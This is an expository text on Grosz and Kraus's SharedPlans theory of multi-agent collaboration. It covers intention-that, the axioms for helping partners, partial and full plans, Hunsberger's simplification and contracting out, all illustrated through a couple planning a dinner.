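Grosz and Kraus distinguish an intention-to, which must be directed at the agent's own action, from an intention-that, which is directed at a proposition and may concern someone else. Each also has a potential form, for an intention that the agent is considering but has not yet checked against its other commitments.

| Attitude | In symbols | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
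| Intention-to | Int.To(*G*, α, *Ti*, *T*α, *C*α) | Kate intends to make the appetizer |
| Intention-that | Int.Th(*G*, *prop*, *Ti*, *Tprop*, *Cprop*) | Kate intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna |
| Potential intention-to | Pot.Int.To, with the same arguments as Int.To | Kate is considering making spinach squares |
| Potential intention-that | Pot.Int.Th, with the same arguments as Int.Th | Nobody has taken on the coffee, and Kate is considering a commitment to one of them making it |

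*G* is the agent, *Ti* is when she has the intention, and the second time is when the action is to happen or the proposition is to hold. The context *C* records the constraints on the action, such as finishing by seven, and the larger purpose the action serves.

Intentions-to and intentions-that both rule out conflicting intentions and constrain what the agent does when a plan fails. Kate's intention to make the appetizer also commits her to means-ends reasoning about it and, eventually, to making it. Her intention that Dan succeeds does not directly commit her to either. It may lead her to adopt an intention-to, such as an intention to help Dan, and she has to reason about means only once she has adopted it.

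Grosz and Kraus illustrate this with the dessert. Dan has agreed to whip the egg whites, chop the nuts and whip the cream. Kate intends that he be able to do these things, so she doesn't ask him to plant the vegetable garden at the same time, leaves him the mixer when he needs it, and talks the problem over with him if the egg whites won't whip. Otherwise she doesn't think about how to chop nuts. Dan also has to weigh his own intentions against each other, such as when he decides whether to watch the evening news instead of working on the cake.

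Grosz and Kraus deny that Int.Th(*G*, *prop*) always implies Int.To(*G*, Achieve(*prop*)), where Achieve is a function that takes a proposition and returns the general action of bringing it about. The agent may not know how to bring the proposition about, or may be unable to do anything that would. If they are right, the second operator, Int.Th, cannot be replaced by Int.To applied to Achieve(*prop*).

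Grosz and Kraus disagree here with defenders of the own action condition. If "Kate intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna" is short for "Kate intends to do what it takes to make him able", then intending-that entails intending-to, and Kate has no such intention when there is nothing she can do about it. Ferrero's boundary between goals and wishes raises a similar doubt from the other side of the dispute. Grosz and Kraus can reply that even a helpless Kate is committed to something, since she still must not take the pan. That seems enough to distinguish her attitude from a wish, whether or not "intention" is the best word for it. The entailment would also be a bad rule for partners, because Kate would have to plan how to get the lasagna made through Dan, when they divided the work so that he would handle it.

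### The single lasagna pan

The axiom that protects the pan is A1. Leaving out times and contexts, it comes to this:

Bel(*G*, CONF(α, β)) ⇒ ¬(Int.Tx(*G*, α) ∧ Int.Ty(*G*, β))

Here α and β may each be an action or a proposition. Int.Tx and Int.Ty stand for "intending to" when applied to an action and "intending that" when applied to a proposition. An agent who believes that α and β conflict cannot intend both. CONF holds when the agent can't do both actions, when an action would make a proposition false or the proposition would prevent the action, or when two propositions can't both be true.

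Suppose there is only one lasagna pan, and every recipe for lasagna or spinach squares uses it. Kate considers making spinach squares for the appetizer, which gives her a potential intention-to. Before adopting it, she checks it against her other intentions, including her intention that Dan be able to make lasagna. Making the squares would prevent him from doing so, so she drops the idea and considers mushroom puffs. Both conflicting intentions are Kate's, so the theory treats a conflict between two people as a conflict among one person's intentions, which the older single-agent account could already handle.

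It matters that her intention is about the lasagna in particular, because if she intended only that they make dinner, she could take the pan and reason that Dan could cook spaghetti instead. Grosz and Kraus concede that a theory could also keep her from taking the pan by combining her commitment to dinner with her belief that Dan intends to make lasagna, but they think this would require a more complicated way of reconciling intentions.

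The assumption that *every* lasagna recipe uses the pan matters too. Formally, Kate intends that there be some recipe *R* such that CBA(Dan, lasagna, *R*), where CBA abbreviates "can bring about". If another recipe uses a roasting tin instead, Dan can still make lasagna after Kate has taken the pan. Her two intentions then don't conflict, and A1 permits her to take it even if Dan has already chosen a recipe that needs it, although a considerate cook would leave it for him. The formula requires only that a partner be able to do his part in some way, not in the way he has chosen.

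A1 also applies only to conflicts that the agent knows about. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's recipe calls for mushrooms, she can intend to use all the mushrooms in the house for her puffs and also intend that he be able to make the lasagna. Grosz and Kraus consider two complete remedies. Kate could work out every way Dan might cook and every ingredient he might use, but avoiding all of those conflicts would leave her with very few options. Or Kate and Dan could tell each other every detail of their plans, which would take an enormous amount of talk. Neither is practical, so Grosz and Kraus leave the designer to decide how much agents should share. Where an unforeseen conflict would cause serious problems, for example, the designer can have recipes list the resources that people might compete for.

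### When to help

Avoiding conflict is a minimal kind of support. Three further axioms lead agents to consider doing something for a partner.

A5 covers direct help. In simplified form:

Int.Th(*G*, *prop*) ∧ ¬Bel(*G*, *prop*) ∧ Bel(*G*, *G* can do α, and doing α would make *prop* true) ⇒ Pot.Int.To(*G*, α)

Kate intends that Dan be able to make the main course, but he has to collect his child from child care and she no longer believes he can do both. She believes she could free him to cook by fetching the child, so she forms a potential intention to go. This becomes an intention if she has the time and nothing conflicts with it. If she believes Dan can manage both without help, A5 doesn't apply. The action may also be a remark, such as telling Dan when she notices that they both need the mushrooms. She may report a failure of her own for a similar reason.

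A6 covers indirect help. Perhaps Kate can't leave the kitchen, but she can telephone Jon, who can collect the child. Her call would enable Jon to free Dan, so she considers making it.

Neither axiom determines who helps, so in a group of four, three people might each form a potential intention to drive to the child care centre. Grosz and Kraus expect the group's procedures to prevent such duplication, but they don't specify those procedures.

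A7 applies when the partner can already do her part but help would make the whole job cheaper. The helper must belong to a group with a SharedPlan, intend that the partner be able to do her part, and believe that he can do the helpful act. There is also a test of cost:

cost of the joint activity without the help − cost of the joint activity with the help > econ(cost of the helpful act)

The helper bears all the costs. The function econ sets how large the saving must be in proportion to the effort. In Grosz and Kraus's examples, Dan offers to pick up ingredients for Kate's mushroom puffs, and he chops an extra onion for her while chopping his own. They give no figures, so the ones below are invented. Costs are in minutes of Dan's evening, the totals include the time he spends helping, and econ returns half the cost of the helpful act.

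| What Dan might do | His total without helping | His total with helping | Saving | Half the cost of helping | Does he consider it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop an onion (2 minutes), so that he waits less for Kate | 90 | 85 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Fetch her ingredients (20 minutes), so that he waits less for Kate | 90 | 84 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Chop an onion (2 minutes), which saves Kate 10 minutes but him none | 90 | 92 | −2 | 1 | No |

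Even in the first row, Dan forms only a potential intention. He still has to check it against his other commitments that evening, because the test doesn't cover them.

The last row is awkward for a theory of collaboration because A7 gives Dan no reason to spend two minutes saving Kate ten. A5 doesn't either, because he already believes that she can make the appetizer. Grosz and Kraus say in a footnote that A7 presumes a less charitable helper than an alternative that also counted savings to other people. They chose A7 because it is simpler. But they wanted to explain help like chopping an onion for somebody else, and A7 explains it only when the helper gains.

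### An operator without a definition

Grosz and Kraus define intention-to for a basic-level action as a commitment to do the action and a belief that one can. For a complex action, they define it through the agent's plan. They leave intention-that undefined, as a primitive operator constrained by axioms, and write that a full formalization "must be the subject of another paper".

A designer can use the axioms to build an agent that checks for conflicts and looks for ways to help. The axioms describe only what follows from having an intention-that, not when an agent has one, how long it lasts, or how strongly it should weigh against the agent's private plans. Grosz and Kraus do not formalize commitment itself or the mechanisms for reconciling intentions.

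Under another axiom, A3, agents who believe they have this attitude are always right. If Kate believes that she intends that Dan succeed, then she does. This simplifies the definition of a shared plan, because a mutual belief that everyone is committed to dinner now guarantees that everyone is. A designer can build a program to satisfy this axiom, but people can sincerely believe that they are committed to a friend's success and then do nothing about it.

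The theory also has no degrees of belief. An agent can intend an action only if it believes that it can perform the action successfully, a requirement that Grosz and Kraus call too strong. Kate can't intend to make puffs if she believes she is unable to, but she may well intend to make them with some doubt about how they will turn out. Grosz and Kraus would have preferred to require only that her confidence be above some threshold, but they had not found a suitable computational model.

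The same rigidity affects helping. Under A5 Kate considers only acts that she believes *would* make Dan able to cook, so she doesn't consider an act that would probably do so, even if it takes little effort. She also often can't tell whether he needs help because, by design, the theory doesn't require her to know his recipe.

### Helping under uncertainty

*Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) replaced all-or-nothing belief with probabilities for deciding when to help. In its example, Alice is making the entree for a dinner party and Bob the appetizer. Alice learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. Bob may be making stuffed mushrooms or a salad, and Alice's entree may spoil if she spends too long looking for him. Whether she should look for him depends on how likely he is to be making the mushrooms.

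Alice represents her guesses in what Kamar and colleagues call a probabilistic recipe tree. Some nodes are actions whose parts must all be done, such as making both an appetizer and an entree. Others are choices, with a probability on each branch. In one tree, mushroom puffs have a probability of 0.7 and two salads share the remaining 0.3. To find a plan's chance of success, the agent multiplies the chances of parts that must all succeed and, at each choice, averages the branches' chances of success, weighted by the branch probabilities. It combines these chances with values and costs to get the expected benefit to the group.

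The tree also saves space. If each action has *n* recipes, each recipe has *m* steps, and there are *d* levels of detail, listing every complete recipe separately would take on the order of *n*^(*m*^*d*) entries, whereas the tree grows as (*nm*)^*d*. For three recipes, three steps and two levels, these formulas give 19,683 for the list and 81 for the tree.

Three rules use the tree:

- An agent does a helpful act if adding it to the predicted plan raises the group's expected benefit, after costs.
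- It tells a partner something if the partner's likely change of recipe would benefit the group by more than the cost of telling.
- It asks a question if the expected benefit, averaged over the possible answers, exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dinner is worth 100 if everyone can eat the appetizer and 60 if not, and that Bob would switch if he knew about the allergy. At a 0.7 chance of mushrooms, telling him is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28. If the loss from leaving the stove is 20, Alice should go. At a 0.2 chance, telling him is worth only 8, so she should stay.

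These rules count benefits to the whole group, so under them Dan would chop the onion to save Kate ten minutes. They also produce an intention-to immediately, whereas A5 to A7 produce only a potential one. But they still use intention-that as an undefined primitive, because an agent counts as committed to the group's success if it belongs to a group with a SharedPlan and *intends that* the group select the recipe the agent believes best for the group.

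Kamar and colleagues tested the rules in Colored Trails, a computer game in which players cross a board of coloured squares by giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Some squares were traps. Only one player, the observer, could see the traps, and neither player could see the other's chips. Reaching the main goal earned 100 points and each smaller goal 10, and each player's score depended partly on the other's. The observer could give away chips or warn about traps, and the partner could ask about them, but each of these actions carried a penalty. Each strategy's result was an average over 500 games.

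For gifts of chips, they compared their rule with giving a random chip and with never giving any. When the observer knew which chips the partner had, the rule did significantly better than both. When the observer was very unsure, it did not do significantly better than never helping, except when helping cost 30. The paper's claim that its agents outperformed the alternatives in all cases is therefore too strong. The weaker result under uncertainty makes sense, since a gift is useful only if it is the chip the partner lacks.

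For communication, the experiment compared the rules for telling and asking with two alternatives, always warning the partner and never communicating. The rules did at least as well as both at every cost and level of uncertainty. Kamar and colleagues describe the alternatives as axiomatic, but Grosz and Kraus's axioms prescribe neither. A7 has its own cost test, and every potential intention must pass a check against the agent's other commitments. The experiment supports weighing the cost of help over following a fixed policy, but it doesn't compare the probabilistic rules with A5 to A7.

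Who should start the conversation depended on what each player knew. Telling worked best when the observer had a good idea of the partner's chips and could judge which traps mattered. When traps changed often, asking did as well or better, because the partner expected changes and knew its own route. Asking relies on that expectation being right, since a partner that wrongly thinks the board is changing keeps asking useless questions, and if it mistakes a changing board for a stable one, it walks into a trap without asking.

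## Plans made from incomplete recipes

Kate doesn't have to know how Dan makes lasagna, and when they agree on the menu, Dan may not know either. He may have picked lasagna because he likes it, intending to find a recipe later. Neither Pollack's simple plan nor Grosz and Sidner's SharedPlan* specified what agents need in place of a missing recipe. *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities* (Grosz and Kraus, 1993) revised the theory so that a joint action could contain further joint actions. The longer 1996 version also specified the minimum an agent or group must know about how to do something to have a plan to do it.

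### Recipe trees and five kinds of plan

A recipe for a complex action lists smaller actions, some of which need recipes of their own. For example, a recipe for dinner might list making the appetizer, the lasagna and the dessert, and the recipe for the lasagna might list making the sauce, preparing the pasta, layering and baking. Expanding each action in this way produces a recipe tree with dinner at the top. The tree is complete when every branch ends in a basic-level action, such as turning the oven knob.

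Each agent has its own library of recipes, so a group may have to assemble its tree from pieces that different members know. A recipe may also leave out details, such as who does a step or when, and the agents must fill these in before their plan is complete.

Grosz and Kraus define five predicates for plans:

| Predicate | Name | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| FIP | Full individual plan | One agent has a complete recipe tree and intends to do everything in it, apart from what it will get others to do |
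| PIP | Partial individual plan | One agent has only part of this, perhaps no recipe at all, but has a way of finding the rest |
| FSP | Full SharedPlan | A group has agreed on a recipe, and its members have full plans for all the parts |
| PSP | Partial SharedPlan | A group is committed to the action, but its recipe, its division of labour or its plans for the parts have gaps |
| SP | SharedPlan | A group has a full SharedPlan, or has a partial one and a full SharedPlan for completing it |

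Each predicate abbreviates a long formula about the beliefs and intentions of individuals. There is no general predicate for an individual plan, because intention-to serves that purpose. An agent intends a complex action if it has a full plan for it, or if it has a partial plan and a full plan for completing the partial one. A partial plan alone is not enough. For example, Dan may know a lasagna recipe and be considering every step without having committed to making lasagna.

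Full plans are rare in practice. Most agents leave some decisions until they need to make them, so they don't have a full plan until they have done some of the work. The definition of a full plan is useful mainly as a stopping rule. An agent can compare its present state with the definition to see what it still has to find out or decide, and stop planning when nothing is missing.

### Ability and belief in ability

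The definitions also need a way to express what agents can do. CBA, for "can bring about", relates an agent to an action and a recipe, at a given time and under given constraints. For a basic-level action, it holds if the agent can execute the action. For a complex action α and recipe *R*, leaving out times, the condition is:

CBA(*G*, α, *R*, Θ) ⇔ *R* is a recipe for α, and for every step β in *R*, either there is a recipe *R*β such that CBA(*G*, β, *R*β, Θ ∪ {ρ}), or *G* can get someone else to do β

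Here Θ stands for the constraints on the whole action and ρ for those the recipe adds. Constraints therefore accumulate down the tree. If Dan wants to make his own tomato sauce, he must consider whether he can have it ready in time for dinner at seven and whether he can have the pressure cooker for the hour the sauce recipe requires.

The group version, CBAG, requires that each single-agent step be one that some member can do, and that each joint step be one that some subgroup can do.

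Whether either predicate is true depends on the facts rather than the agent's beliefs. CBA is false if *R* isn't a recipe for the action, even if the agent is confident that it is. The plan definitions therefore use the ability predicates only inside statements of belief or intention, where they become very weak. Kate can believe that there is some recipe by which she can make the appetizer without having any recipe in mind.

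An agent with a full plan is in a state between these two. With such a plan, Kate has a particular recipe for every complex action in her tree and believes she can execute all the basic-level actions she hasn't passed to others, but any of these beliefs may be false. Grosz and Kraus define a separate predicate for this state, BCBA ("believe can bring about"), and prove by induction on the height of the tree that any agent with a full individual plan satisfies it.

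### The unassembled bicycle

Suppose Kate buys a bicycle that comes in pieces, in a box with a set of instructions. Before she reads them, she may not know a single step. According to Grosz and Kraus, she can still have a partial plan to assemble the bicycle if:

- she believes that there is a recipe for assembling it;
- she intends to find the recipe and has a full individual plan for finding it;
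- she believes that the recipe she finds will consist of steps that she can do or can get someone else to do.

Kate satisfies these conditions if she believes that the instructions are complete, that she can read them, and that she can handle each step when she reaches it. At this point she has a full plan for reading the instructions, but not for building the bicycle.

As she reads, she forms a potential intention to do each step and checks it against her other commitments. She may decide to attach the front fork and the wheels herself and pay Dan to fit and oil the chain. Her plan can still be incomplete in four ways. She may not have reached the last page of the instructions. She may intend to attach the fork without knowing how. She may have decided to pay Dan without working out how to pay him. She may not have checked whether assembling the frame fits with the rest of her afternoon.

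The plan can also become less complete. If Kate finds that she can't do one of the steps, she may have to look for a recipe that doesn't include it.

These requirements are weak. Kate might find a recipe for her appetizer by calling her mother, looking in a cookbook, or doing both and then deciding whether she prefers her old favourite. Even waiting to choose among these options later might count. Grosz and Kraus want to exclude only people who have no idea how to find a recipe or no commitment to finding one. Nearly anyone can ask somebody for a recipe, so the condition about ability probably excludes more cases. A person who wants to run a mile in three minutes can ask a coach how, but she is unlikely to believe that she could follow the answer.

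### Why the plan to finish planning must be full

It may seem odd that a theory of partial plans requires a full plan for anything. The reason is a regress in the definition of intention. In simplified form, for a complex action:

Int.To(*G*, α) ⇔ FIP(*G*, α), or PIP(*G*, α) together with FIP(*G*, Elaborate_Individual(α))

Elaborate_Individual is the process of turning a partial plan into a full one. The agent finds recipes for the complex steps, checks its potential intentions against its other commitments, and makes sure it can execute the basic-level actions.

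Suppose a partial plan for this process were enough. Kate would have a partial plan for the bicycle and a second partial plan for finishing the first. To count as intending to finish the first plan, she would also need a third plan for finishing the second, which could again be partial, and so on without end. She could satisfy the definition at every level without ever being committed to something she knew how to do.

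Requiring a full plan for the elaboration ends the series at its first step. Grosz and Kraus considered ending it one step later, by allowing a partial plan for the elaboration and requiring a full plan for elaborating that partial plan. But this would need a special, stronger notion of intention, and they saw no benefit because the elaboration process can already be very general and explore several alternatives.

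A computer program can easily meet the requirement of having a full plan for elaborating its partial one, since this amounts to being committed to running one of its planning procedures. The requirement fits people less well, because someone may sincerely intend to write a novel without having any complete procedure for working out how. If sitting down every morning to think about the novel counts as a procedure, the requirement excludes hardly anyone. This problem is less serious because Grosz and Kraus present their definitions as norms for building rational agents and don't claim to describe human collaboration completely.

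### Dinner, clause by clause

Grosz and Kraus write out the full SharedPlan for dinner. It is 5 p.m. on 8 May, and Kate and Dan are expecting their friends Joan and Max. Kate will make the appetizer from 7 to 7:30, Dan will make the lasagna from 7:30 to 8, and they will make dessert together from 8 to 9. They have to cook indoors, and Dan's kitchen has to be clean.

The table gives the clauses for the whole dinner and for the appetizer, without times and contexts. *K* is Kate, *D* is Dan, and MB means that they mutually believe what follows.

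| Requirement | In symbols | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the whole | MB(Int.Th(*K*, Do({*K*, *D*}, dinner)) ∧ Int.Th(*D*, Do({*K*, *D*}, dinner))) | They mutually believe that each intends that they make dinner together |
| An agreed recipe | MB(*R*dinner ∈ Recipes(dinner)) | They mutually believe that the appetizer, lasagna and dessert, made in a clean kitchen, will count as dinner |
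| An assigned step | Int.To(*K*, appetizer) ∧ MB(Int.To(*K*, appetizer)) | Kate intends to make the appetizer, and they mutually believe this |
| A plan for the step | ∃*R* FIP(*K*, appetizer, *R*) | Kate has a full plan for the appetizer, using a particular recipe |
| Belief in the doer's ability | MB(∃*R* [CBA(*K*, appetizer, *R*) ∧ FIP(*K*, appetizer, *R*)]) | They mutually believe that there is a recipe by which Kate can make the appetizer and for which she has a full plan |
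| Commitment to the doer's success | MB(Int.Th(*D*, ∃*R* CBA(*K*, appetizer, *R*))) | They mutually believe that Dan intends that Kate be able to make it |

The clauses for the lasagna are the same, with the names exchanged. The dessert is different because it is a joint action. Intentions-to belong to individuals, so nobody has an intention-to toward the dessert as a whole. Instead, Kate and Dan have a second full SharedPlan inside the one for dinner, with its own recipe and assignments, such as Dan's whipping the egg whites. This removes the old restriction that every joint action must divide directly into actions by single agents. A third cook who helped with dinner but not dessert would have to intend that Kate and Dan be able to make the dessert, but this requirement doesn't apply here because they are the only cooks.

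The clause about belief in Kate's ability combines two beliefs, and Dan can hold either without the other. He might think that Kate can make the appetizer but that she doubts it herself, in which case he can't count on her to go ahead. He might also think that she is confident but has a recipe that won't work. The plan is full only if he believes both that she can make the appetizer and that she has a complete plan she believes she can carry out.

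Kate and Dan don't need the same reasons for cooking. Kate may be hungry while Dan wants company. Each also has a private name for the plan in memory, so computer agents built on the theory need a way to refer to the plan in terms their partners will understand.

The clauses for the dinner as a whole contain ten mutual beliefs when written out, and the plan for the dessert adds more. Kate and Dan wouldn't state most of these aloud, but Kate has to tell Dan enough about her cooking to convince him that she can make the appetizer.

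### Some recipe, or a particular one

The rows for Kate's plan and for the belief in her ability both contain "∃*R*" ("there is a recipe *R*"). Its position differs between the two rows and determines who has to know the recipe.

Dan may believe that somebody has moved the corkscrew without suspecting anyone in particular. The formula for his belief is Bel(*D*, ∃*x* Moved(*x*)). If he believes Kate moved it, then there is a particular person he believes moved it, which is ∃*x* Bel(*D*, Moved(*x*)). The first formula doesn't imply the second.

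In the row for Kate's plan, the quantifier is outside her beliefs, so there is a particular recipe that she believes is for the appetizer and whose steps she intends to carry out. In the row for belief in her ability, the quantifier is inside the mutual belief, so Dan only needs to believe that there is some recipe that Kate can use and has planned with. He could believe this because she has cooked for him before, even if he doesn't know whether she is making mushroom puffs or something else. For dessert, they must both know the recipe because both will carry it out.

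As a result, a group can have a full SharedPlan even if no member knows the whole recipe tree, can do all the actions in it, or intends to do them all. This makes the theory much more realistic for large jobs, where nobody could keep every detail in mind.

### How a group fills the gaps

A partial SharedPlan can have the same four kinds of gap as Kate's plan for the bicycle. The group may know only part of the recipe, or none of it. A member or subgroup may have accepted a step but have only a partial plan for it. The group may have decided to give a step to an outsider but not have a full plan for arranging it. Or the group may not have decided yet who will do a step.

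The members must be committed to the whole action from the start. If Kate and Dan agree to make dessert but have no recipe, each must already intend that they make it, and they must mutually believe that each intends this. They must also mutually believe that there is a recipe they can carry out, and have a full SharedPlan for finding it. SharedPlan* did not specify these conditions.

Grosz and Kraus call the group's process for finding or extending a recipe Select_Rec_GR. Each member searches for recipes separately, and the group then has to choose among the results or combine them, as when Kate knows a good recipe for cake and Dan knows one for icing. The members also need to judge when to stop searching alone, since half a recipe may be enough if someone else has the other half. The choice may also depend on the division of labour. For example, Kate may know a recipe for dinner that will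 work only if Dan agrees to do certain parts of it. Once the group has chosen a recipe, every member considers committing to *someone's* doing each new step, whereas an agent planning alone would consider doing each step itself.

Elaborate_Group is the process of turning the whole partial plan into a full one. It includes choosing who will do each step. Suppose that dinner also requires coffee and nobody has taken it on. Kate and Dan mutually believe that one of them can make it, and each has a potential intention that one of them do so. From there, the process could go like this:

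1. Each checks this potential intention against other commitments and adopts it, so each now intends that one of them make the coffee.
2. By the axioms for helping, each considers actions that would bring this about, such as making the coffee or persuading the other to make it.
3. Dan forms a potential intention to make it and finds that it fits with the lasagna. He now has a partial plan for the coffee and a full plan for completing it, so he intends to make it.
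4. He tells Kate enough for them to mutually believe that he intends to make the coffee and can.
5. Kate gives up her general intention that somebody make it for the more specific intention that Dan be able to, after checking that this, too, fits with her other commitments.

Both cooks may do the second step, and both may start the third. Designers can prevent this duplication by having someone assign the jobs, but then the agents spend time on the assignment instead.

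If a subgroup takes on a step, its members must also agree to act jointly and agree on how they will look for a recipe and complete their plan.

### What the theory leaves unsettled

The timetable for dinner prevents some conflicts over resources. If Kate uses the lasagna pan for her appetizer, she will have finished with it by 7:30, when Dan needs it. But no timetable will help if she uses up the mushrooms without knowing that he needs them for his recipe.

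Every clause in the definition of a full SharedPlan can still hold. Each cook has a complete recipe and intends to follow it, and they mutually believe, falsely, that Dan will be able to make the lasagna. A full plan therefore leaves the agents nothing to decide, but it can still be bound to fail. Grosz and Kraus list better reasoning about shared resources among the problems they leave open.

Grosz and Kraus also leave open how groups make decisions. A group with only a partial SharedPlan counts as having a SharedPlan if it also has a full SharedPlan for completing the partial one, so its members must already agree on a way of settling recipes and assignments. This blocks the regress for groups as it does for individuals, but it demands more of them, because a single agent can start its own planning procedure whenever it likes, whereas no member can run the group's procedure alone. Grosz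 and Kraus say that designers will have to build at least some of these procedures into computer agents, and they remark that groups of people often struggle for a while to reach consensus on such matters. Taken literally, the definition implies that two strangers who have agreed to cook together, but not on how to choose the menu, don't yet have a SharedPlan. That seems too strict for people, who often work out how to decide while they are deciding, but it is sensible for software, which can't easily improvise a procedure.

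### Hunsberger's simplification

The definitions are also hard to reason with. They take up several pages of formulas, and Grosz and Kraus leave proofs of soundness and completeness for further study. In *Making SharedPlans More Concise and Easier to Reason About* (1998), Luke Hunsberger, then at Harvard, raised the more specific question of when agents who believe that they have a SharedPlan really do have one. This matters to a designer because an agent can consult only its own beliefs.

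The difficulty comes from the same quantifiers that make it unnecessary for Dan to know Kate's recipe. Kate may believe that she has a full plan for the pastry using some recipe, without believing this of any particular recipe. Her belief doesn't imply that the plan exists, because one can't in general move "there is" from inside a belief to outside it.

Hunsberger's remedy is to record the group's choices explicitly in a SharedPlan tree. Each node represents an action and shows whether it is basic or complex and whether it is resolved. To resolve an action, the group chooses a person or subgroup to do it. A person must then intend to do the action, or a subgroup must have a SharedPlan for it, with the support of the rest of the group. For example, "lasagna, Dan" would be a complex resolved node, and "coffee", with no name attached, would be a complex unresolved one. The tree for a partial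 plan also has other trees attached, which represent the group's plans for finding recipes, choosing agents and completing the plan. The plan predicates take the tree as their argument, so they no longer have to assert that suitable recipes and agents exist for choices the group has already made.

Two other changes shorten the definitions. Hunsberger treats an individual plan as the SharedPlan of a group with one member, which makes FIP and PIP unnecessary. Each definition also separates the top level of a plan, which concerns the whole group, from the subplans, which concern only the agents working on them.

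With these changes, Hunsberger proves that a group has a full SharedPlan if it meets two sets of conditions. The first set concerns belief. Kate and Dan must mutually believe that the top level of their dinner plan meets the requirements, Kate must believe the same of her appetizer plan, and so on down the tree. The second set concerns knowledge of the tree. For instance, Kate and Dan must both know which actions have been assigned and to whom, but only Kate has to know how the appetizer divides into steps. If they mutually believe that every action has been assigned, that belief must also be true.

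A companion theorem is roughly the converse. If the top level of the dinner plan meets the requirements, and Kate and Dan have suitable knowledge of it, they mutually believe that they have *some* full SharedPlan for dinner. Dan can therefore be confident, without seeing Kate's recipe, that everything is settled.

A designer can use the theorems to identify which beliefs agents have to establish and which of them have to be correct, but the theorems don't make those beliefs any easier to get right. They also assume that agents are never wrong about their own commitments, and they use a standard logic in which agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which was Ramsay's objection to the 1990 volume. Hunsberger's account is brief partly because it leaves out outside contractors, times, constraints and the reasons behind actions to simplify the presentation. Representing the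 7:30 handover of the pan would require restoring some of these elements.

Grosz and Kraus published a follow-up, *The Evolution of SharedPlans*, in 1999. Hunsberger, who cites it as forthcoming, refers readers to it for a detailed discussion of intention-that, which the 1996 paper had left for later work. Hunsberger's definition of a partial SharedPlan differs from the 1996 one. Under the 1996 definition, once Dan had taken on the lasagna, he and Kate had to mutually believe that he could make it. In Hunsberger's version, each need only intend that they come to believe this, so Dan can volunteer first and convince Kate later. Hunsberger's requirements for unassigned steps are stricter. The 1996 definition required Kate and Dan only to believe that one of them could make the coffee and to be considering a commitment to its getting made. Hunsberger also requires them to have a full SharedPlan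 for choosing who will make it.

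## Delegating part of a plan to another agent

Kate and Dan can also use people who have no part in their plan. Dan might pay his son five dollars to chop the onions, or get Tony to make the noodles for the lasagna. Grosz and Kraus call this contracting out. Their meaning is closer to what economists call incentive contracting, in which one party gives another a reason to act. Other researchers had used "contracting" for ways of coordinating programs that already work together.

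An intention-to covers only the agent's own actions, so Dan has to find an action of his own that will get Tony to make the noodles. In the formulas below, β is the action Dan hands over (making the noodles) and γ is the action he uses to get Tony to do it.

### The noodle deal

In Grosz and Kraus's example, Dan is using his mother's lasagna recipe and decides that the most efficient course is to have Tony make the noodles. His γ is a barter agreement that exchanges the noodles for an evening's child care. The predicate GTD, for "get to do", describes what the agreement has to achieve. Leaving out times:

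GTD(*G*, γ, *Gc*, β, Θ) ⇔ [Do(*G*, γ) ⇒ Int.To(*Gc*, β) ∧ ∃*R* CBA(*Gc*, β, *R*, Θ)]

*G* is the client, *Gc* is the contractor, and Θ stands for the constraints, such as having the noodles ready by 7:30. If Dan makes the deal, Tony will intend to make the noodles, and there will be a recipe by which he can. The arrow has to mean that the deal would bring this about, because an ordinary logical implication would make GTD true of every deal that Dan never makes.

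The full formula also includes Tony's reason for his intention. In this theory, an agent usually does a smaller action as part of a larger one, as Dan does when he boils pasta for lasagna. But Tony's noodle-making isn't part of making the agreement, so Grosz and Kraus write his reason only as an unspecified function of the two actions, *f*(β, γ). The theory doesn't specify what would make a reason sufficient, and the formula doesn't represent Tony considering whether one evening of child care is worth a batch of noodles.

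Grosz and Kraus admit that GTD may seem too strong, because it presumes a lack of will in the contractor and a great deal of knowledge about recipes. They respond that GTD, like the ability predicates, appears in plans only inside a belief, so Dan may believe that the deal will work and be wrong.

A further predicate, CC ("can contract"), says when an agent is able to contract something out:

CC(*G*, β, Θ) ⇔ there are a contractor *Gc*, an action γ and a recipe *R*γ such that CBA(*G*, γ, *R*γ, Θ) ∧ GTD(*G*, γ, *Gc*, β, Θ)

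In other words, Dan must be able to do γ himself, and γ must get Tony to make the noodles. The constraints apply to both actions. If the whole lasagna has to cost less than twenty dollars, for instance, that limits both what Dan can offer Tony and what Tony can put in the noodles.

Dan may be able both to make the noodles himself and to contract the task out to Tony. The definition of ability allows for both options, but Dan must choose one to have a full plan.

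The choice also changes the recipe tree. If Dan makes the noodles himself, "make noodles" divides into mixing, rolling and cutting the dough. If he contracts them out, it has a single branch, the agreement with Tony, which divides into Dan's own steps, such as phoning Tony and proposing the exchange. Grosz and Kraus call the result an extended recipe tree. The basic-level actions at the ends of its branches are all Dan's, and it doesn't include Tony's recipe.

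For Dan's plan to be full, four conditions must hold:

| Requirement | In symbols | For the noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the deal will work | Bel(*D*, GTD(*D*, γ, Tony, β)) | Dan believes that the agreement will get Tony to make the noodles |
| Intention to make the deal | Int.To(*D*, γ) | Dan intends to make the agreement |
| Commitment to the contractor's ability | Int.Th(*D*, ∃*R* CBA(Tony, β, *R*)) | Dan intends that Tony be able to make the noodles |
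| A plan for the deal | ∃*R*γ FIP(*D*, γ, *R*γ) | Dan has a full plan for making the agreement, unless he can simply do it at will |

Because Dan is committed to Tony being able to do his task, he must not knowingly get in Tony's way. In Grosz and Kraus's example, if Kate hires someone to change her car's oil on Monday afternoon, she shouldn't also intend to drive the car to a meeting then. Dan should also be willing to help, perhaps by finding Tony somewhere to hang the noodles to dry. A separate axiom, A8, lets Dan consider fetching Tony's ingredients if this would save Dan himself enough to be worth the effort.

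Grosz and Kraus reason that a client has no control over a contractor's planning. If Dan contracts with Tony to make the noodles for a lasagna, Dan's plan for the lasagna can therefore be full while Tony is still looking for a noodle recipe.

Oddly, the conditions also allow Dan's plan to be full even if he doesn't intend to provide the evening of child care he agreed to. His γ is the agreement, which he completes as soon as the two of them agree. The child care comes later and isn't part of making lasagna. A designer could close this gap by choosing a different γ, such as paying in advance, or by defining an agreement so that making one includes intending to keep it.

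### Groups and chains

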